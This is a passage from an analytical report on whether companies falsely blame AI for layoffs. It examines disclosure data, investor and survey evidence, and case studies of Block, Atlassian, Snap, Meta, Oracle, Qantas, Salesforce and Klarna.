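Andy Challenger talks to employers as part of his job, and his firm reads far more layoff announcements than most people do. But he gave no figures for how many AI-attributed layoffs were budget shifts, and announcements seldom include enough detail to tell. His remarks are stronger evidence that budget shifts are common than that they outnumber layoffs where AI was a pretext.

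His view of the future was closer to Droege's. AI-attributed cuts set their record in May, but he said in that month's report that AI "isn't yet the jobpocalypse some predicted". He expected AI to make workers more productive, as spreadsheets and email had, and thought the open question was how fast it would change the workforce. In August he noted that announced hiring plans had risen by 25% over the year, and concluded that AI was shifting the labour market without "dismantling it".

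### What employers tell New York

According to *New York Requires Companies to Disclose AI Role in Mass Layoffs*, more than 160 companies filed WARN notices in the first year that New York asked about automation's role in layoffs. The notices covered nearly 28,300 workers, and no company blamed automation.

Employers who tick the checkbox for automation then select the technology responsible on a second screen, where the choices include AI and robotics, according to TheWrap's *New York Becomes First State* and Gutstein and Uddin's (2025) *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*. An employer can therefore tick the checkbox without blaming AI, for instance because a warehouse has installed new sorting machines.

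The contrast with Challenger's count is less damning than it looks because the two cover different periods. The New York Department of Labor had received no "yes" answers by the end of January 2026, according to Briefly's *No Company Has Admitted to Replacing Workers With AI in New York*. Most of the AI-attributed cuts in Challenger's count came after that. During most of New York's first year, employers across the country blamed AI for only about 5% of announced cuts.

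If 5% of the 160 companies should have said yes, the chance that none would is 0.95^160, or about 1 in 3,700. But the 5% is a share of jobs, and a few very large announcements accounted for most of those jobs, so the share of companies was probably smaller. If only 1% of the companies should have said yes, the chance that none would is about 1 in 5, and a result of zero would not be surprising.

Even so, 1% seems too low for such a broad question. New York asks whether any kind of automation contributed, while Challenger looks for a single reason, so many employers whose cuts Challenger would put under restructuring or costs should answer yes to New York. It is hard to believe that no automation contributed to any of the layoffs at 160 companies. Most likely, some employers gave incomplete answers on the form. Briefly mentions that employers risk damaging their reputations by admitting that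 they replaced workers with automation.

This makes the form ambiguous evidence for Droege's claim. The zero would support him if employers were truthful on the form and exaggerated in public, but it would count against him if they were truthful in public and kept quiet on the form. A better test would compare companies' public statements blaming AI for specific New York layoffs with the notices for the same layoffs.

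The form would miss many AI layoffs even if every employer answered fully. New York's rules apply to employers with at least 50 full-time staff, according to SHRM's *NY Proposes AI Layoff Disclosure Rule Under WARN Act*. In general, they must file if they lay off at least 25 full-time employees who make up a third of the workforce at one location, or 250 in all. A bank that dismissed 200 of the 2,000 people at its headquarters would not have to file, nor would an employer that shrank only by leaving vacancies unfilled.

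### The federal reporting bill

The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which Senators Hawley and Warner announced in Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (2025), would close some of these gaps by requiring quarterly reports. The reports would go to the Department of Labor, which would publish the results, and would cover layoffs, unfilled positions, hiring and retraining, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Unveil Bill Requiring AI Layoff Reporting*.

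Data on unfilled positions would be the most useful addition. A company that uses AI to avoid hiring has no layoff to announce, so it may not appear in Challenger's count of cuts or on New York's form. Hiring figures would also show whether companies that blame AI for layoffs are adding other staff to work with it, which would fit a reorganisation better than right-sizing.

The bill has made little progress. The Senate sent it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions on 5 November 2025, the day it was introduced, and the congressional record of the bill still showed no later action in June 2026. At the beginning of August, the only enacted law in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's list of selected AI bills, was the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which does not address layoffs. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* counts six bills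 on AI and work that members of Congress introduced in the year to mid-March 2026.

If Congress passed it, employers would still decide which layoffs were due to AI. Companies that exaggerate to investors might be more careful when they report to the Department of Labor, and the difference between the two figures would help measure washing. But companies that really had replaced people with AI might also become more careful about saying so. Andy Challenger expects regulation to make companies more careful in their public announcements, and thinks it will make AI's impact on jobs "more opaque".

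## Why would a company blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway?

Commentators have suggested four reasons why a company might blame AI for ordinary job cuts: to please investors, to hide overhiring or weak sales, to avoid a quarrel with the government over tariffs, and to push the remaining staff to learn AI. Some managers admit to the financial reasons. There is little evidence for the tariff and training reasons, and companies also have good reasons not to mention AI.

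### Pleasing investors

In January, Fortune (2026) described a debate about how to present possible job cuts. "I'd rather focus on AI than falling demand," one participant said, because then "you look ahead of the curve instead of behind it". The speaker is anonymous and was stating a preference, but the remark explains the motive clearly.

In the past, share prices tended to rise when a company announced layoffs as part of a strategic restructuring, and to fall when the cause was declining sales or rising costs, according to Clifford (2025) in *Goldman Sachs expects layoffs to keep rising*. A manager who could persuade investors that AI was behind a layoff might therefore see the share price rise instead of fall.

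By late 2025 this no longer seemed to work. Goldman Sachs analysts compared recent layoff announcements with companies' earnings reports and share prices. Most of the increase in announcements came from companies that gave "benign" reasons, such as restructuring driven by automation and new technology. Their shares fell by an average of 2%, and those of companies that cited restructuring fell further. Clifford gives no sample size, and the "benign" reasons include more than AI.

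The analysts thought investors did not believe the companies. Those announcing layoffs had faster growth in capital spending, debt and interest costs than comparable companies in the same industries, and slower growth in profits. The analysts suggested that the real purpose of the cuts might have been to offset rising interest costs and falling profitability. The comparison with similar companies is some of the better evidence for Droege's charge, but capital spending includes AI data centres. If a company borrowed to build them and then cut staff to pay the interest, it was shifting its budget from staff to AI, and AI was a cause of those layoffs.

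Ma (2026), in *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity*, describes a larger study with similar results for share prices, covering hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs by listed US companies over five years. The average return on the AI layoff announcements was close to zero, and more than half had returns that were negative or close to zero. The payments company Block, whose shares jumped, was an exception. Ma, a business professor at the University of Pittsburgh, also found that some companies had laid people off before investing in AI, to free up capital for it.

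Briefs.co reports a cruder count by CNBC. Of 23 companies in the S&P 500 index that had tied layoffs to AI, 13 were trading lower on 15 May 2026 than on the day they announced the cuts. Those 13 had fallen by about 25% on average, a figure that leaves out the ten companies whose shares had not fallen. If each company's shares were as likely to fall as to rise, 13 or more of the 23 would fall about a third of the time. The count also covers periods of very different lengths, eight months for Salesforce and less than four for Nike, and many things besides layoffs can move a share price in that time. An event study avoids most of this problem by looking only at the days around an announcement and subtracting the movement of the wider market.

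These results don't show that blaming AI is useless, because they don't show how the shares would have moved after a different explanation. If admitting to falling sales would have lowered the share price by 6%, a manager would do better to blame AI and see it fall by 2%. To measure that difference, a researcher would have to compare companies in equally poor shape that made similar cuts but gave different reasons. Neither Goldman's analysts nor Ma seems to have done this.

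Managers may also keep blaming AI to please investors after this has stopped working. A critic quoted in Fortune (2026) pointed out that many companies only say they expect AI to cover the work, and do so "because that's what they think investors want to hear".

The largest technology companies need to justify their spending on AI. O'Brien (2025), in *Laying off workers because of AI is more of a fashionable excuse*, reported that Wall Street had welcomed promises of leaner staffing from companies with huge AI budgets. Google had just raised its planned capital spending for the year to $85 billion. Sophia Velastegui, formerly Microsoft's chief AI officer, said that "AI costs a lot of money" and that layoffs can offset the expense, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026). She added that AI was becoming the convenient explanation for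 any reduction in staff. Both remarks may apply to a company that cuts staff to fund AI but finds it easier to talk about the technology's abilities than its cost.

### What hiring managers admit

HR Dive reported that in December 2025, 59% of companies in a survey of 1,000 US hiring managers said they present layoffs or hiring slowdowns as driven by AI "because it plays better with stakeholders than saying the real reason is financial constraints". Taken at face value, the answers mean that most of these companies were doing almost exactly what Droege described four months later.

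The survey came from Resume.org, whose press release, *The Great Turnover* (2026), calls the company "the leading platform for building a resume". Such a company gains from headlines that make people worry about their jobs. The survey statement also combines a practice with a motive, so managers who agreed with only half of it had to accept or reject the whole. It covers hiring slowdowns as well as layoffs. Many hiring managers also have no part in deciding on mass layoffs, so they may be guessing at the real reason.

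The 59% is also hard to reconcile with what employers said in public. In 2025 they blamed AI for only about 5% of the cuts in Challenger's count. The first figure is a share of companies and the second a share of jobs, and a small firm's explanation to its own staff would never reach Challenger. Even so, if most companies were exaggerating AI's role in their cuts, more of their announcements should have cited it.

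Other answers in the survey suggest that companies commonly exaggerate AI's real effects as well as using it as a pretext. Nine per cent of companies said AI had completely replaced people in certain roles, and another 45% said it had partly reduced the need for new hires. If every manager answered both questions, at least 13% of companies must have both felt some real effect of AI on staffing and admitted to using AI as cover for money trouble. The survey is decent evidence that managers see AI as the more flattering explanation, but it is nearly useless for measuring how many layoffs are washed.

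### Andreessen and the overstaffed company

Marc Andreessen takes the accusation much further than Droege does. "Essentially, every large company is overstaffed," he said on the 20VC podcast in March 2026, as Angelo reports. He estimated that all of them are overstaffed by at least 25%, most by 50% and many by 75%. He attributed the layoffs to overhiring after the pandemic began, and argued that until December 2025 AI "was not actually good enough to do any of the jobs" that companies were cutting.

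The hiring boom was real; Amazon, for example, doubled its headcount between 2019 and 2021. Borrowing was also very cheap until the Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from near zero in early 2022 to more than 5% the next year. Low rates make it easier to justify hiring people for projects that may not pay off for a decade, and those jobs look expensive when rates rise.

The timing of the slump in technology hiring also supports Andreessen. In July 2025 technology job postings were 36% below their level of early 2020, according to research by the job site Indeed, described by O'Brien. The fall began before the new AI tools arrived. Brendon Bernard, an economist at Indeed, said technology postings had followed much the same path as those for jobs with little AI exposure. If AI had been the main cause, the exposed jobs should have done clearly worse. However, Indeed found the deepest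 declines in entry-level technology jobs, and the shift in experience requirements was more recent, so AI may have had some part in that.

But the boom explains the cuts of 2022 and 2023 better than those of 2026. Alphabet, Google's parent company, cut 12,000 jobs in 2023 after its own hiring spree. Companies that overhired in 2021 had years to correct the mistake before Andreessen spoke. Some may have been slow to do so, or may have overhired again, as Scale AI did in its rush into generative AI. Andreessen could also reply that large companies are always overstaffed, pandemic or not, but then the pandemic would no longer support his argument.

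Andreessen's percentages are harder to defend. A company with 25% more people than it needs could dismiss 20% of them and still have enough staff. At 50% it could dismiss a third, and at 75% about 43%. Yet Meta cut about 10% in the spring of 2026 and Snap about 16%. Block's 40% cut was as large as those figures imply, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, conceded that some of it was due to overhiring. If so many large companies had this much surplus staff and a perfect excuse for removing it, it is odd that most of them cut so little.

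Many companies that cut jobs did not blame AI. Amazon cut nearly 30,000 jobs in the year before Andreessen's interview, and Angelo attributes the cuts to too many layers and too much bureaucracy, which are typical reasons for right-sizing. Amazon's doubled headcount is also weak evidence of surplus office staff, since most of its employees work in warehouses. In the first 11 months of 2025, US employers blamed "market and economic conditions" for 245,000 announced cuts, more than four times as many as they blamed on AI, according to Fortune's article on the critic.

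Andreessen's point about what AI could do cannot show that cuts planned after December 2025 were a pretext, because he thought the technology had become good enough by then. It also doesn't rule out that managers made earlier cuts because they expected the technology to improve. He is also a prominent investor in AI companies, which do better if the public does not see their products as a threat. The overhiring argument makes it likely that a good share of technology layoffs would have happened without AI, but it is much weaker evidence about other industries or about how many companies lied about the reason.

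### Avoiding a quarrel over tariffs

In 2025 and 2026, a US company that blamed layoffs on tariffs was blaming the president's trade policy. AI was a safer explanation because it gave no politician a reason to take offense.

The evidence for this motive is indirect. In a September 2025 Resume.org survey of 1,000 US business leaders, 39% of companies planning or making cuts named tariffs and trade policy as a reason, and 35% named AI (*6 in 10 Companies Plan To Lay Off Employees in 2026*, 2025). But employers attribute few of the cuts in Challenger's count to tariffs, which might suggest they are more honest in surveys than in public.

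However, the same reasoning would suggest that companies underreported AI too, since the survey's 35% for AI is far above the 5% of announced cuts that employers blamed on AI that year. Most of the gap probably exists because companies in the survey could give several reasons, while Challenger files each cut under one. A company that wanted to avoid mentioning tariffs could also say "restructuring" instead of blaming AI. The motive is believable for importers and manufacturers, but there is little evidence that it led many companies to blame AI.

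### Pushing the remaining staff to learn AI

A chief executive who says that AI made a thousand jobs unnecessary is also telling everyone else to learn to use AI. Droege's warning about those who "didn't adapt" carries the same message, whether he meant firms or employees. Sending that message could be a reason to stress AI even when a company cut jobs to save money.

Blaming AI for layoffs appears to be a poor way to get people to use it. Ma and colleagues studied millions of employee reviews on Glassdoor and found that comments on AI were much more negative than the reviews as a whole. Comments about job security were the most negative by far. After a company announced layoffs due to AI, its employees' sentiment towards AI dropped sharply. Companies whose staff felt worse about AI also tended to be less productive, but this is a correlation, and bad management could easily cause both. Managers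 were consistently optimistic about AI in about 10,000 earnings call transcripts, but their optimism was not significantly related to productivity.

Managers might still blame AI to motivate people, not knowing that it backfires. But these results don't show that they do, and this is the weakest of the four explanations.

### Reasons to keep quiet about AI

A company also has a reason to hide AI's part in a layoff, because disclosing it can hurt morale. Wei Cai, who studies accounting at Columbia Business School, links generative AI to employees' worries about job security and to worse ratings for chief executives. A company that needs its staff to adopt AI has little to gain from telling them that AI has just replaced their colleagues.

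The public is also wary of AI's effect on jobs. In a CBS News and YouGov poll of 2,287 people in August 2026, 61% of US adults thought AI would ultimately mean fewer economic opportunities for most people, while 21% expected more. A Pew survey in June found that 73% of Americans under 30 expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next two decades. Both polls appear in Axios' *CEOs shift messaging around AI and layoffs* (2026), where Andy Challenger warns that a company can acquire "a really negative perception" if people think it is trying to automate its employees' jobs. It could lose customers and recruits as a result.

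Unions give an employer another reason to stay silent about AI's role in layoffs. If Montefiore had agreed that software replaced its 12 nurses, it would have given their union an argument for the next negotiation. Employees may also go to court. Fortune reported that 26 Meta employees accused Mark Zuckerberg in July 2026 of using AI to target people on medical, parental or family leave for layoffs. Their complaint is about how Meta chose people, not why it cut jobs, but a company that has boasted of AI's part in a layoff may find such suspicions harder to answer.

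Given the securities rules on misleading investors and New York's question on WARN notices, a cautious lawyer would probably advise a company to say as little as possible about AI to investors or on the notices.

Some job losses caused by AI may therefore go unreported. People Matters reports that among laid-off workers whose employers had not told them AI was involved, 39% of Generation Z, 31% of millennials and 25% of Generation X suspected that automation had contributed. These suspicions are poor evidence, because employees rarely see the budget or plan behind a layoff, and people who regularly read about AI layoffs will wonder whether AI contributed to their own.

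### Warner's accusation and the change of message

On the same day and at the same event, Senator Mark Warner made nearly the opposite accusation, that chief executives were publicly playing down the scale of the job cuts they were considering, according to Semafor. Both could be right, because Droege was talking about the reasons for layoffs and Warner about the size of future ones. A company might attribute 500 cuts to AI while keeping quiet about a plan for 5,000 more.

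Warner names no company in Semafor's brief account. Senators do hear things from executives in private, but Warner was also sponsoring the bill that would make companies report AI layoffs, and the case for it is stronger if they are hiding something. His claim is about as strong as Droege's, since both are informed impressions that outsiders can't check.

By August 2026 executives were more careful about what they said about AI and jobs. Axios contrasts their statements with earlier boasts, such as the Swedish payments company Klarna's 2024 claim that its AI assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents. Etsy's chief executive said the online marketplace's 220 job cuts "weren't driven by AI". Patreon, which runs memberships for artists and writers, cut 20% of its jobs but said it had not done so in the belief that AI could replace humans. Microsoft said AI was not replacing the 4,800 roles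 it had eliminated in July. All three added that AI was changing how they worked or which skills they needed. An Etsy spokesperson said the company had looked for a way to "acknowledge those two truths".

These denials do not rule out every way AI could have led to the cuts. Microsoft denied that AI had replaced the workers, but Fortune (2026) noted that the company was still spending billions on AI data centres, so it may have shifted money from staff to AI. Patreon's wording also rules out cuts made in anticipation of what AI will do, but not a reorganisation around AI. Because denials reassure staff and customers, they deserve as much suspicion as boasts to investors.

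Andy Challenger described the trend differently in the same month, saying that companies had gone from hedging to citing AI aggressively. His firm's figures for the spring and early summer support this, but the sharp fall in AI's share of announced cuts after July fits Axios's account better. It seems unlikely that AI nearly stopped replacing people in August and started again in November. The share more likely changed because of what companies were willing to say and when a few large announcements were made.

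The new caution may be partly sincere. In a survey by the consultancy EY-Parthenon, the share of chief executives who expected AI investment to lead to large job cuts fell from about 46% in January 2025 to 20% in May 2026, according to 凤凰网科技's *美国科技巨头态度突变* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. The economist David Autor suggested there that executives may have noticed that the labour market was changing more slowly than they had expected, or may have realised that it is bad business to say your product will wreck the economy. The AI companies had a particular reason to soften their tone, since OpenAI and Anthropic were rumoured to be about to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *AI evangelists chill out on worker-bloodbath rhetoric* (2026).

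All this makes Droege's charge plausible but does not show how often it is true. A company whose AI really does the work has as much reason to tell investors about it as a company that is pretending, so motive alone cannot distinguish them. A company that does not mention AI may have made cuts unrelated to it, or may fear how its staff would react. The temptation to wash layoffs is probably greatest at listed technology companies with large AI budgets, which also weigh most heavily in Challenger's count. Hospitals, consumer brands and employers with strong unions have more reason to hide that AI has replaced workers, and Challenger is most likely to attribute their layoffs to other causes.

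## What do the best-known cases show?

AI played some part in most of the best-known layoffs of 2025 and 2026, but usually a smaller or later part than the company's chief executive implied. The clearest examples of AI taking over work are in customer support at Salesforce and Klarna. Qantas comes closest to fitting Droege's accusation, because it is moving most of the work to people in India.

Five questions help to tell the kinds of cut apart:

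- Did the company name the work AI had taken over?
- Had its headcount grown fast before?
- Was the business in trouble?
- Did the work move to contractors or cheaper countries?
- Did the company later rehire, or did output hold up without the people it dismissed?

If a company says which work AI took over, and then neither rehires for that work nor outsources it, its claim that AI replaced the workers is credible. Fast hiring before the layoffs and a weak business suggest that the company was cutting staff to match its needs. Steady output after the layoffs is harder to interpret, because an overstaffed company could also maintain its output with fewer employees.

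### Block

On 26 February 2026, Jack Dorsey announced that Block, which runs the payment services Square and Cash App, would cut its staff from over 10,000 to just under 6,000. "Intelligence tools have changed what it means to build and run a company," he wrote in Block's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter*. He said a much smaller team could use the tools to do more, and predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. He did not name any task that AI had taken over.

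Block's business was doing well when it announced the cuts. Gross profit had risen by 17% in 2025 and by 24% in the last quarter, and the company raised its 2026 forecast the same day. But Block had been restructuring since 2024 as its shares lagged, according to Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026). The shares rose 17% the morning after the announcement.

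There is good evidence that Block overhired. According to its annual reports, it had fewer than 4,000 employees at the end of 2019 and nearly 13,000 at the end of 2023, though some of the added employees came from companies it bought. Fox Business' *Jack Dorsey cuts nearly half of Block workforce amid major AI overhaul* quotes Dorsey admitting that Block "over-hired during covid" by building separate structures for Square and Cash App. Dorsey added that the company had corrected this in mid-2024, and that critics were overlooking the complexity it had since taken on in lending and banking.

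Block had also been cutting jobs for some time. By late 2024 Dorsey had dismissed more than 1,000 people over several rounds and was telling staff at the music service Tidal to "build like a startup again", according to Fortune (2024). Less than three weeks before the big announcement, Mascarenhas and Mason (2026), in *Dorsey's Block cutting up to 10% of staff in efficiency push*, reported that Block was already shedding up to a tenth of its workforce. A plan that predates the AI explanation is the sort of evidence needed to support Droege's strict charge. However, this plan covers only about 1,000 of the 4,000 jobs and doesn't explain why Dorsey went much further within three weeks.

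Dorsey got the larger number by working out the "minimal number of people" needed to run the company, as Burleigh reported in *Twitter cofounder Jack Dorsey breaks down his thought process* (2026). That is close to a definition of right-sizing, but the minimum depends on the remaining employees' tools.

The AI tools do seem to have helped Block's engineers. Its finance chief, Amrita Ahuja, said developers' speed had risen by more than 40% since September as they adopted AI, according to PYMNTS's *Block Slashes Staff as Primary Banking Actives Jump 22% to 9.3M*. Block's *Form 8-K* (2026) reports that by mid-April each engineer was making over 2.5 times as many changes to the company's live software as in January.

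Some of that increase would have happened without AI. If 40% of the engineers left and the rest took over all their work, changes per engineer would rise to about 1.7 times the old level. At 2.5 times the old level, the smaller team would be making 1.5 times as many changes in total as before. Block did not publish how many engineers it dismissed, and AI tools may split the same work into smaller changes. Still, the figure is hard to explain if Block only removed idle staff.

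Block also said that AI tools were making 15% of its code changes almost by themselves, with a person deciding only whether to release them. That replaces some human work, but much less than the work of 40% of a workforce that included many people who wrote no code. Problems after a code change fell by more than 70% between the first quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. Most of the 2026 quarter came before the cuts, so the drop is better evidence that the tools were improving than that Block could spare 4,000 people.

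Block's later results were good. *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth* (Shaju and Srivastava, 2026) reports that third-quarter gross profit rose 22% and that Block raised its forecast for the year to $12.63 billion. In February it had expected $12.20 billion. But much of the growth came from lending, which was already growing rapidly before the cuts. The volume of Cash App's short-term loans had more than tripled in the year to the end of 2025. Losses on loans and other transactions also rose, by 65.6% to $601.7 million. Block does not subtract those losses from gross profit, and their increase equaled about 40% of the increase in gross profit.

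Block's spending on product development fell by only 11% in the third quarter, according to 商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026). We would expect a larger fall after the company cut more than 40% of its staff. The cuts may have fallen mostly on other departments, or Block may have spent part of the savings on AI, which would make the layoffs partly a budget shift.

Block rehired about four of the 4,000 people it had laid off within weeks, and one of them said that managers had blamed the layoff on a "clerical error", according to Business Today's *Jack Dorsey-led Block rehires a few laid-off employees* (2026).

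Commentators suspected AI washing almost immediately, as Bloomberg reported in *Dorsey's 4,000 Job Cuts at Block Arouse Suspicions of AI-Washing* (2026). By November they had another reason for suspicion, because Block was selling the AI tools it had built for itself and so gained from a reputation for running on them. The strict charge still looks too harsh, since Block had surplus staff but also had working AI and a chief executive who acted on a belief about where AI was going. The loose charge is easier to defend because Dorsey's letter to shareholders didn't mention the overhiring.

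### Atlassian and Snap

Two weeks after Block announced its layoffs, the Australian software company Atlassian said it would cut about 1,600 jobs, a tenth of its workforce. Its chief executive, Mike Cannon-Brookes, was fairly open that the company was shifting its budget to "self-fund further investment" in AI and in sales to large customers, as Ekpotu reported in *More Tech Layoffs* (2026).

Cannon-Brookes also wrote that it would be "disingenuous to pretend" AI had not changed the company's need for people, according to Business Chief's *Atlassian's CEO Announces 1,600 Job Cuts Amid AI Growth*. More than 900 of the jobs were in software research and development, according to Tech Newsday's *Atlassian cuts 10% of workforce as company restructures around AI* (2026). AI coding tools should affect those jobs most, though a software company has many of them to cut with or without AI.

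Five months earlier, in October 2025, Atlassian chief Cannon-Brookes had predicted on a podcast that the company would employ more engineers in five years because there is always more technology to build, according to The Next Web's *Atlassian is cutting 1,600 jobs and replacing its CTO*. That prediction and his later statement could both turn out to be true if Atlassian cuts now and hires later. But if he expected to need more engineers by 2030, he probably did not dismiss hundreds in 2026 because AI had made them unnecessary.

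Atlassian's share price had changed in between, having more than halved since January in a sell-off of software companies that traders called the "SaaSpocalypse". Investors feared that customers would use AI in place of subscription software. Atlassian was still growing strongly, so it had not lost those customers. AI may therefore have contributed to the cuts by frightening shareholders, who then wanted more profit, and this would pass the counterfactual test.

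Right-sizing probably played some part too. Atlassian grew from about 5,000 employees in mid-2020 to roughly 16,000 before the layoffs, and Bloomberg's *Atlassian to Reduce 1,600 Jobs in the Latest AI-Linked Cuts* (2026) reported the cuts alongside a wider industry slowdown since the pandemic. There is little sign of offshoring, since Atlassian cut 250 jobs in India and others in the Philippines, as well as 480 in Australia and 640 in North America.

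On 15 April, the day before Droege spoke in Washington, Snap's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, told staff in *Organizational Changes at Snap* (2026) that the company would lay off about 1,000 people and close more than 300 vacancies. Spiegel cited "rapid advancements" in AI and argued that smaller teams could now do more, according to TechRepublic's *Tech Layoffs Continue* (2026). This general claim about productivity doesn't explain why Snap needed 1,000 fewer people instead of 300 or 2,000.

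Irenic Capital Management, an activist fund, had already publicly urged Snap to eliminate about 1,000 roles, according to The Next Web's *Snap cuts 1,000 jobs as Spiegel bets AI can do the work* (2026). Since the numbers match, shareholder pressure probably decided the size of the cut. AI may still have played a part, because Irenic may have based its estimate on how many roles it thought AI would let Snap do without.

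Snap also had a stronger financial motive than Block or Atlassian. *Snap to Cut 16% of Its Workforce in Quest for Profitability* (Levine, 2026) reports that revenue rose 12% in the first quarter, to $1.53 billion, but that user growth had slowed and governments were restricting teenagers' use of social media. In the autumn, Spiegel had described a "crucible moment" in which Snap had to turn towards profitable growth. The April plan would save more than $500 million a year, according to TheWrap's *Snap to Lay Off 1,000 Employees*. That is more than $500,000 for each of the 1,000 people who left, so Snap was probably saving on other things too.

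Snap had already cut about a fifth of its staff in 2022 and a tenth in 2024, both before AI could have done much of their work. A company that cuts staff every two years is likely to do so again with or without AI. Of the three technology companies that openly cited AI that spring, Snap fits Droege's description best. He named no company, but he may well have been thinking of Snap's memo from the day before when he spoke of ordinary right-sizing.

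### Meta and Oracle

Meta and Oracle are spending so much on data centres that they may be cutting jobs to help pay for them. Meta's capital spending, most of it on AI, was about $72 billion in 2025, and in January 2026 the company forecast $115 billion to $135 billion for the year. A few months later it said it would cut almost 8,000 jobs, which its head of personnel linked to the cost of its other investments.

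The layoffs would cover little of Meta's extra capital spending in cash terms. If each employee costs Meta $400,000 a year in pay, shares and benefits, dismissing 8,000 people would save $3.2 billion a year, or about 7% of the extra $43 billion. But companies spread the cost of data centres over several years in their accounts. If Meta spread the $43 billion evenly over six years, its annual costs would rise by about $7 billion, and the layoffs would offset nearly half of that. A budget shift is therefore believable if Meta wanted to protect its reported profit, but much less so if it wanted cash for construction.

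Meta's headcount is also consistent with right-sizing. It had about 45,000 employees at the end of 2019 and 86,000 at the end of 2022. Mark Zuckerberg cut that to 67,000 within a year, in what he called a "year of efficiency", and then let it rise to nearly 79,000 by the end of 2025. The 2026 layoffs removed about two-thirds of the jobs Meta had added since the low point. Meta made very large profits throughout, so it was not cutting jobs to survive.

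Oracle, which sells databases and cloud computing, began cutting thousands of jobs in March 2026. Overhiring is a weaker explanation there, because its headcount had barely changed, from about 164,000 in May 2023 to 162,000 two years later. Its capital spending was forecast to rise from $21 billion in the financial year to May 2025 to about $50 billion in the next. Unlike Meta, Oracle was spending more cash than its business brought in and was borrowing heavily to cover the difference.

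In January 2026, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen estimated that Oracle could free $8 billion to $10 billion in cash by cutting 20,000 to 30,000 jobs. That would cover about a third of the increase in its capital spending, a far larger share than at Meta. Because the estimate came from outside the company, it is evidence that the savings would matter to Oracle, but not that they motivated its managers.

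If these layoffs were budget shifts, Droege's strict charge does not apply to them. Meta was also fairly candid about offsetting its other investments, which weakens the loose charge against it.

### Qantas and the Australian dispute over offshoring

On 10 November 2026 the airline Qantas said that a deal with the consulting firm Accenture would affect about 850 corporate jobs, 3% of the airline's Australian workforce. Its chief executive, Vanessa Hudson, blamed the "unprecedented" pace of AI, according to The New Daily's *Union slams 'chilling' Qantas decision to cut 850 jobs* (2026). Hudson said that other organisations were using AI to transform how they worked and that standing still was "not an option".

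The details of the deal suggest offshoring, a more familiar reason. Accenture's teams in India will do most of the work, with some remaining in Australia, and automation and AI will transform the work further "over time", according to Xinhua's *Qantas says 850 jobs to be affected by outsourcing deal* (2026). Finance, procurement, human resources and marketing will move first, as Novaknown reported in *Qantas Hands 850 Office Jobs to Accenture's Teams in India* (2026). The first changes are due by mid-2027.

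The Australian Services Union, which represents the employees, accused Qantas of "using AI to launder their cuts to Australian jobs", according to *Australian companies face ‘AI washing’ claims after wave of job cuts, offshoring* (Jose and Chen, 2026). Melissa Donnelly, secretary of the Australian Council of Trade Unions, said companies might be using AI as cover and called for transparency and proper consultation. A Qantas spokesperson did not address the charge of AI washing, but said the airline would keep consulting the unions and was focused on "redeployment opportunities" and support for affected staff.

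Uri Gal, a professor at the University of Sydney Business School, asked why Qantas first has to transfer the work to other people if AI is making these jobs redundant. Gal thought the decision looked like conventional outsourcing, with AI used to help justify it before any productivity gains had arrived.

Qantas did not answer Gal's question this way, but it might see the move to India as a step towards automation. Accenture is also supposed to modernise the airline's systems, processes and data, which would make office work easier to automate. But this would explain why Qantas hired Accenture better than it explains why the work had to go to India, where lower wages are enough to make the deal attractive. Qantas also had ordinary reasons to save money. Its annual profit had fallen by 19.7%, and it was adjusting fares and flights because of higher fuel costs.

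Jose and Chen found that several other Australian companies have cut staff at home while expanding in India, the Philippines and Vietnam, without mentioning AI. If companies make the same kind of cut without AI, Qantas probably would have made its cuts without it too. The telecommunications company Telstra cut jobs at an AI joint venture with Accenture, again with some of the work going to India.

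Qantas is the strongest case for Droege's charge that companies are hiding behind AI. Hudson's emphasis was misleading, although Qantas stated openly that the work would go to India and that AI would come later. If Accenture eventually automates the work, the people who lose their jobs to AI will be contractors in India, and no count of Qantas layoffs will include them.

### Salesforce and Klarna

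Customer support is the best place to look for AI replacing workers because companies can measure it. Each chat ends in an answer or a complaint, and managers can count how many chats people handled and how many AI handled.

Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, said in 2025 that the company had cut its support staff by about 44%, from 9,000 to about 5,000, because AI agents were answering customers. He said that the agents were handling about half of the conversations and that customers were about as satisfied with them as with people. A cut of that size is consistent with the agents' share of the conversations, since a company should need a little over half its staff if AI does half the work.

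Salesforce therefore named the work and gave numbers for it, which Dorsey and Spiegel did not do when they announced their cuts. But it also sells the software, Agentforce, so its account also serves as advertising. Not all of the 4,000 lost their jobs. Salesforce said it had moved hundreds of them into other roles, such as sales, and had stopped filling vacancies in support. It had also overhired in the past, as Benioff admitted when he cut a tenth of the workforce in January 2023. Still, overhiring across the company would not explain why support in particular shrank by almost half.

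Klarna gave the most detailed figures. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of all its customer service chats. The assistant resolved customers' problems in under two minutes, compared with 11 before, and repeat enquiries fell by a quarter. Klarna based its claim about 700 agents on these figures.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, conceded that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting human agents again so that customers could always reach a person. The AI assistant kept working, although newspapers widely reported the change as proof that it had failed. By November 2025 Klarna estimated that the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, more than before the reversal. Most likely, AI could handle most of the simple enquiries,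 but Klarna had also used it for some that were too difficult.

Klarna made hardly any layoffs that it could have blamed on AI. It announced a 10% layoff in 2022, but that was before the assistant existed, when investors were losing confidence in the company. Most of the agents worked for outside contractors, and Klarna's own workforce shrank from about 5,500 in 2022 to around 3,000 in 2025 mainly because it stopped replacing people who left. A count of AI-attributed layoffs would therefore mostly miss the case where AI most clearly took over work. This is a reason for caution about Droege's second claim, because AI could remove many jobs without an employer dismissing anyone.

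### Procter & Gamble

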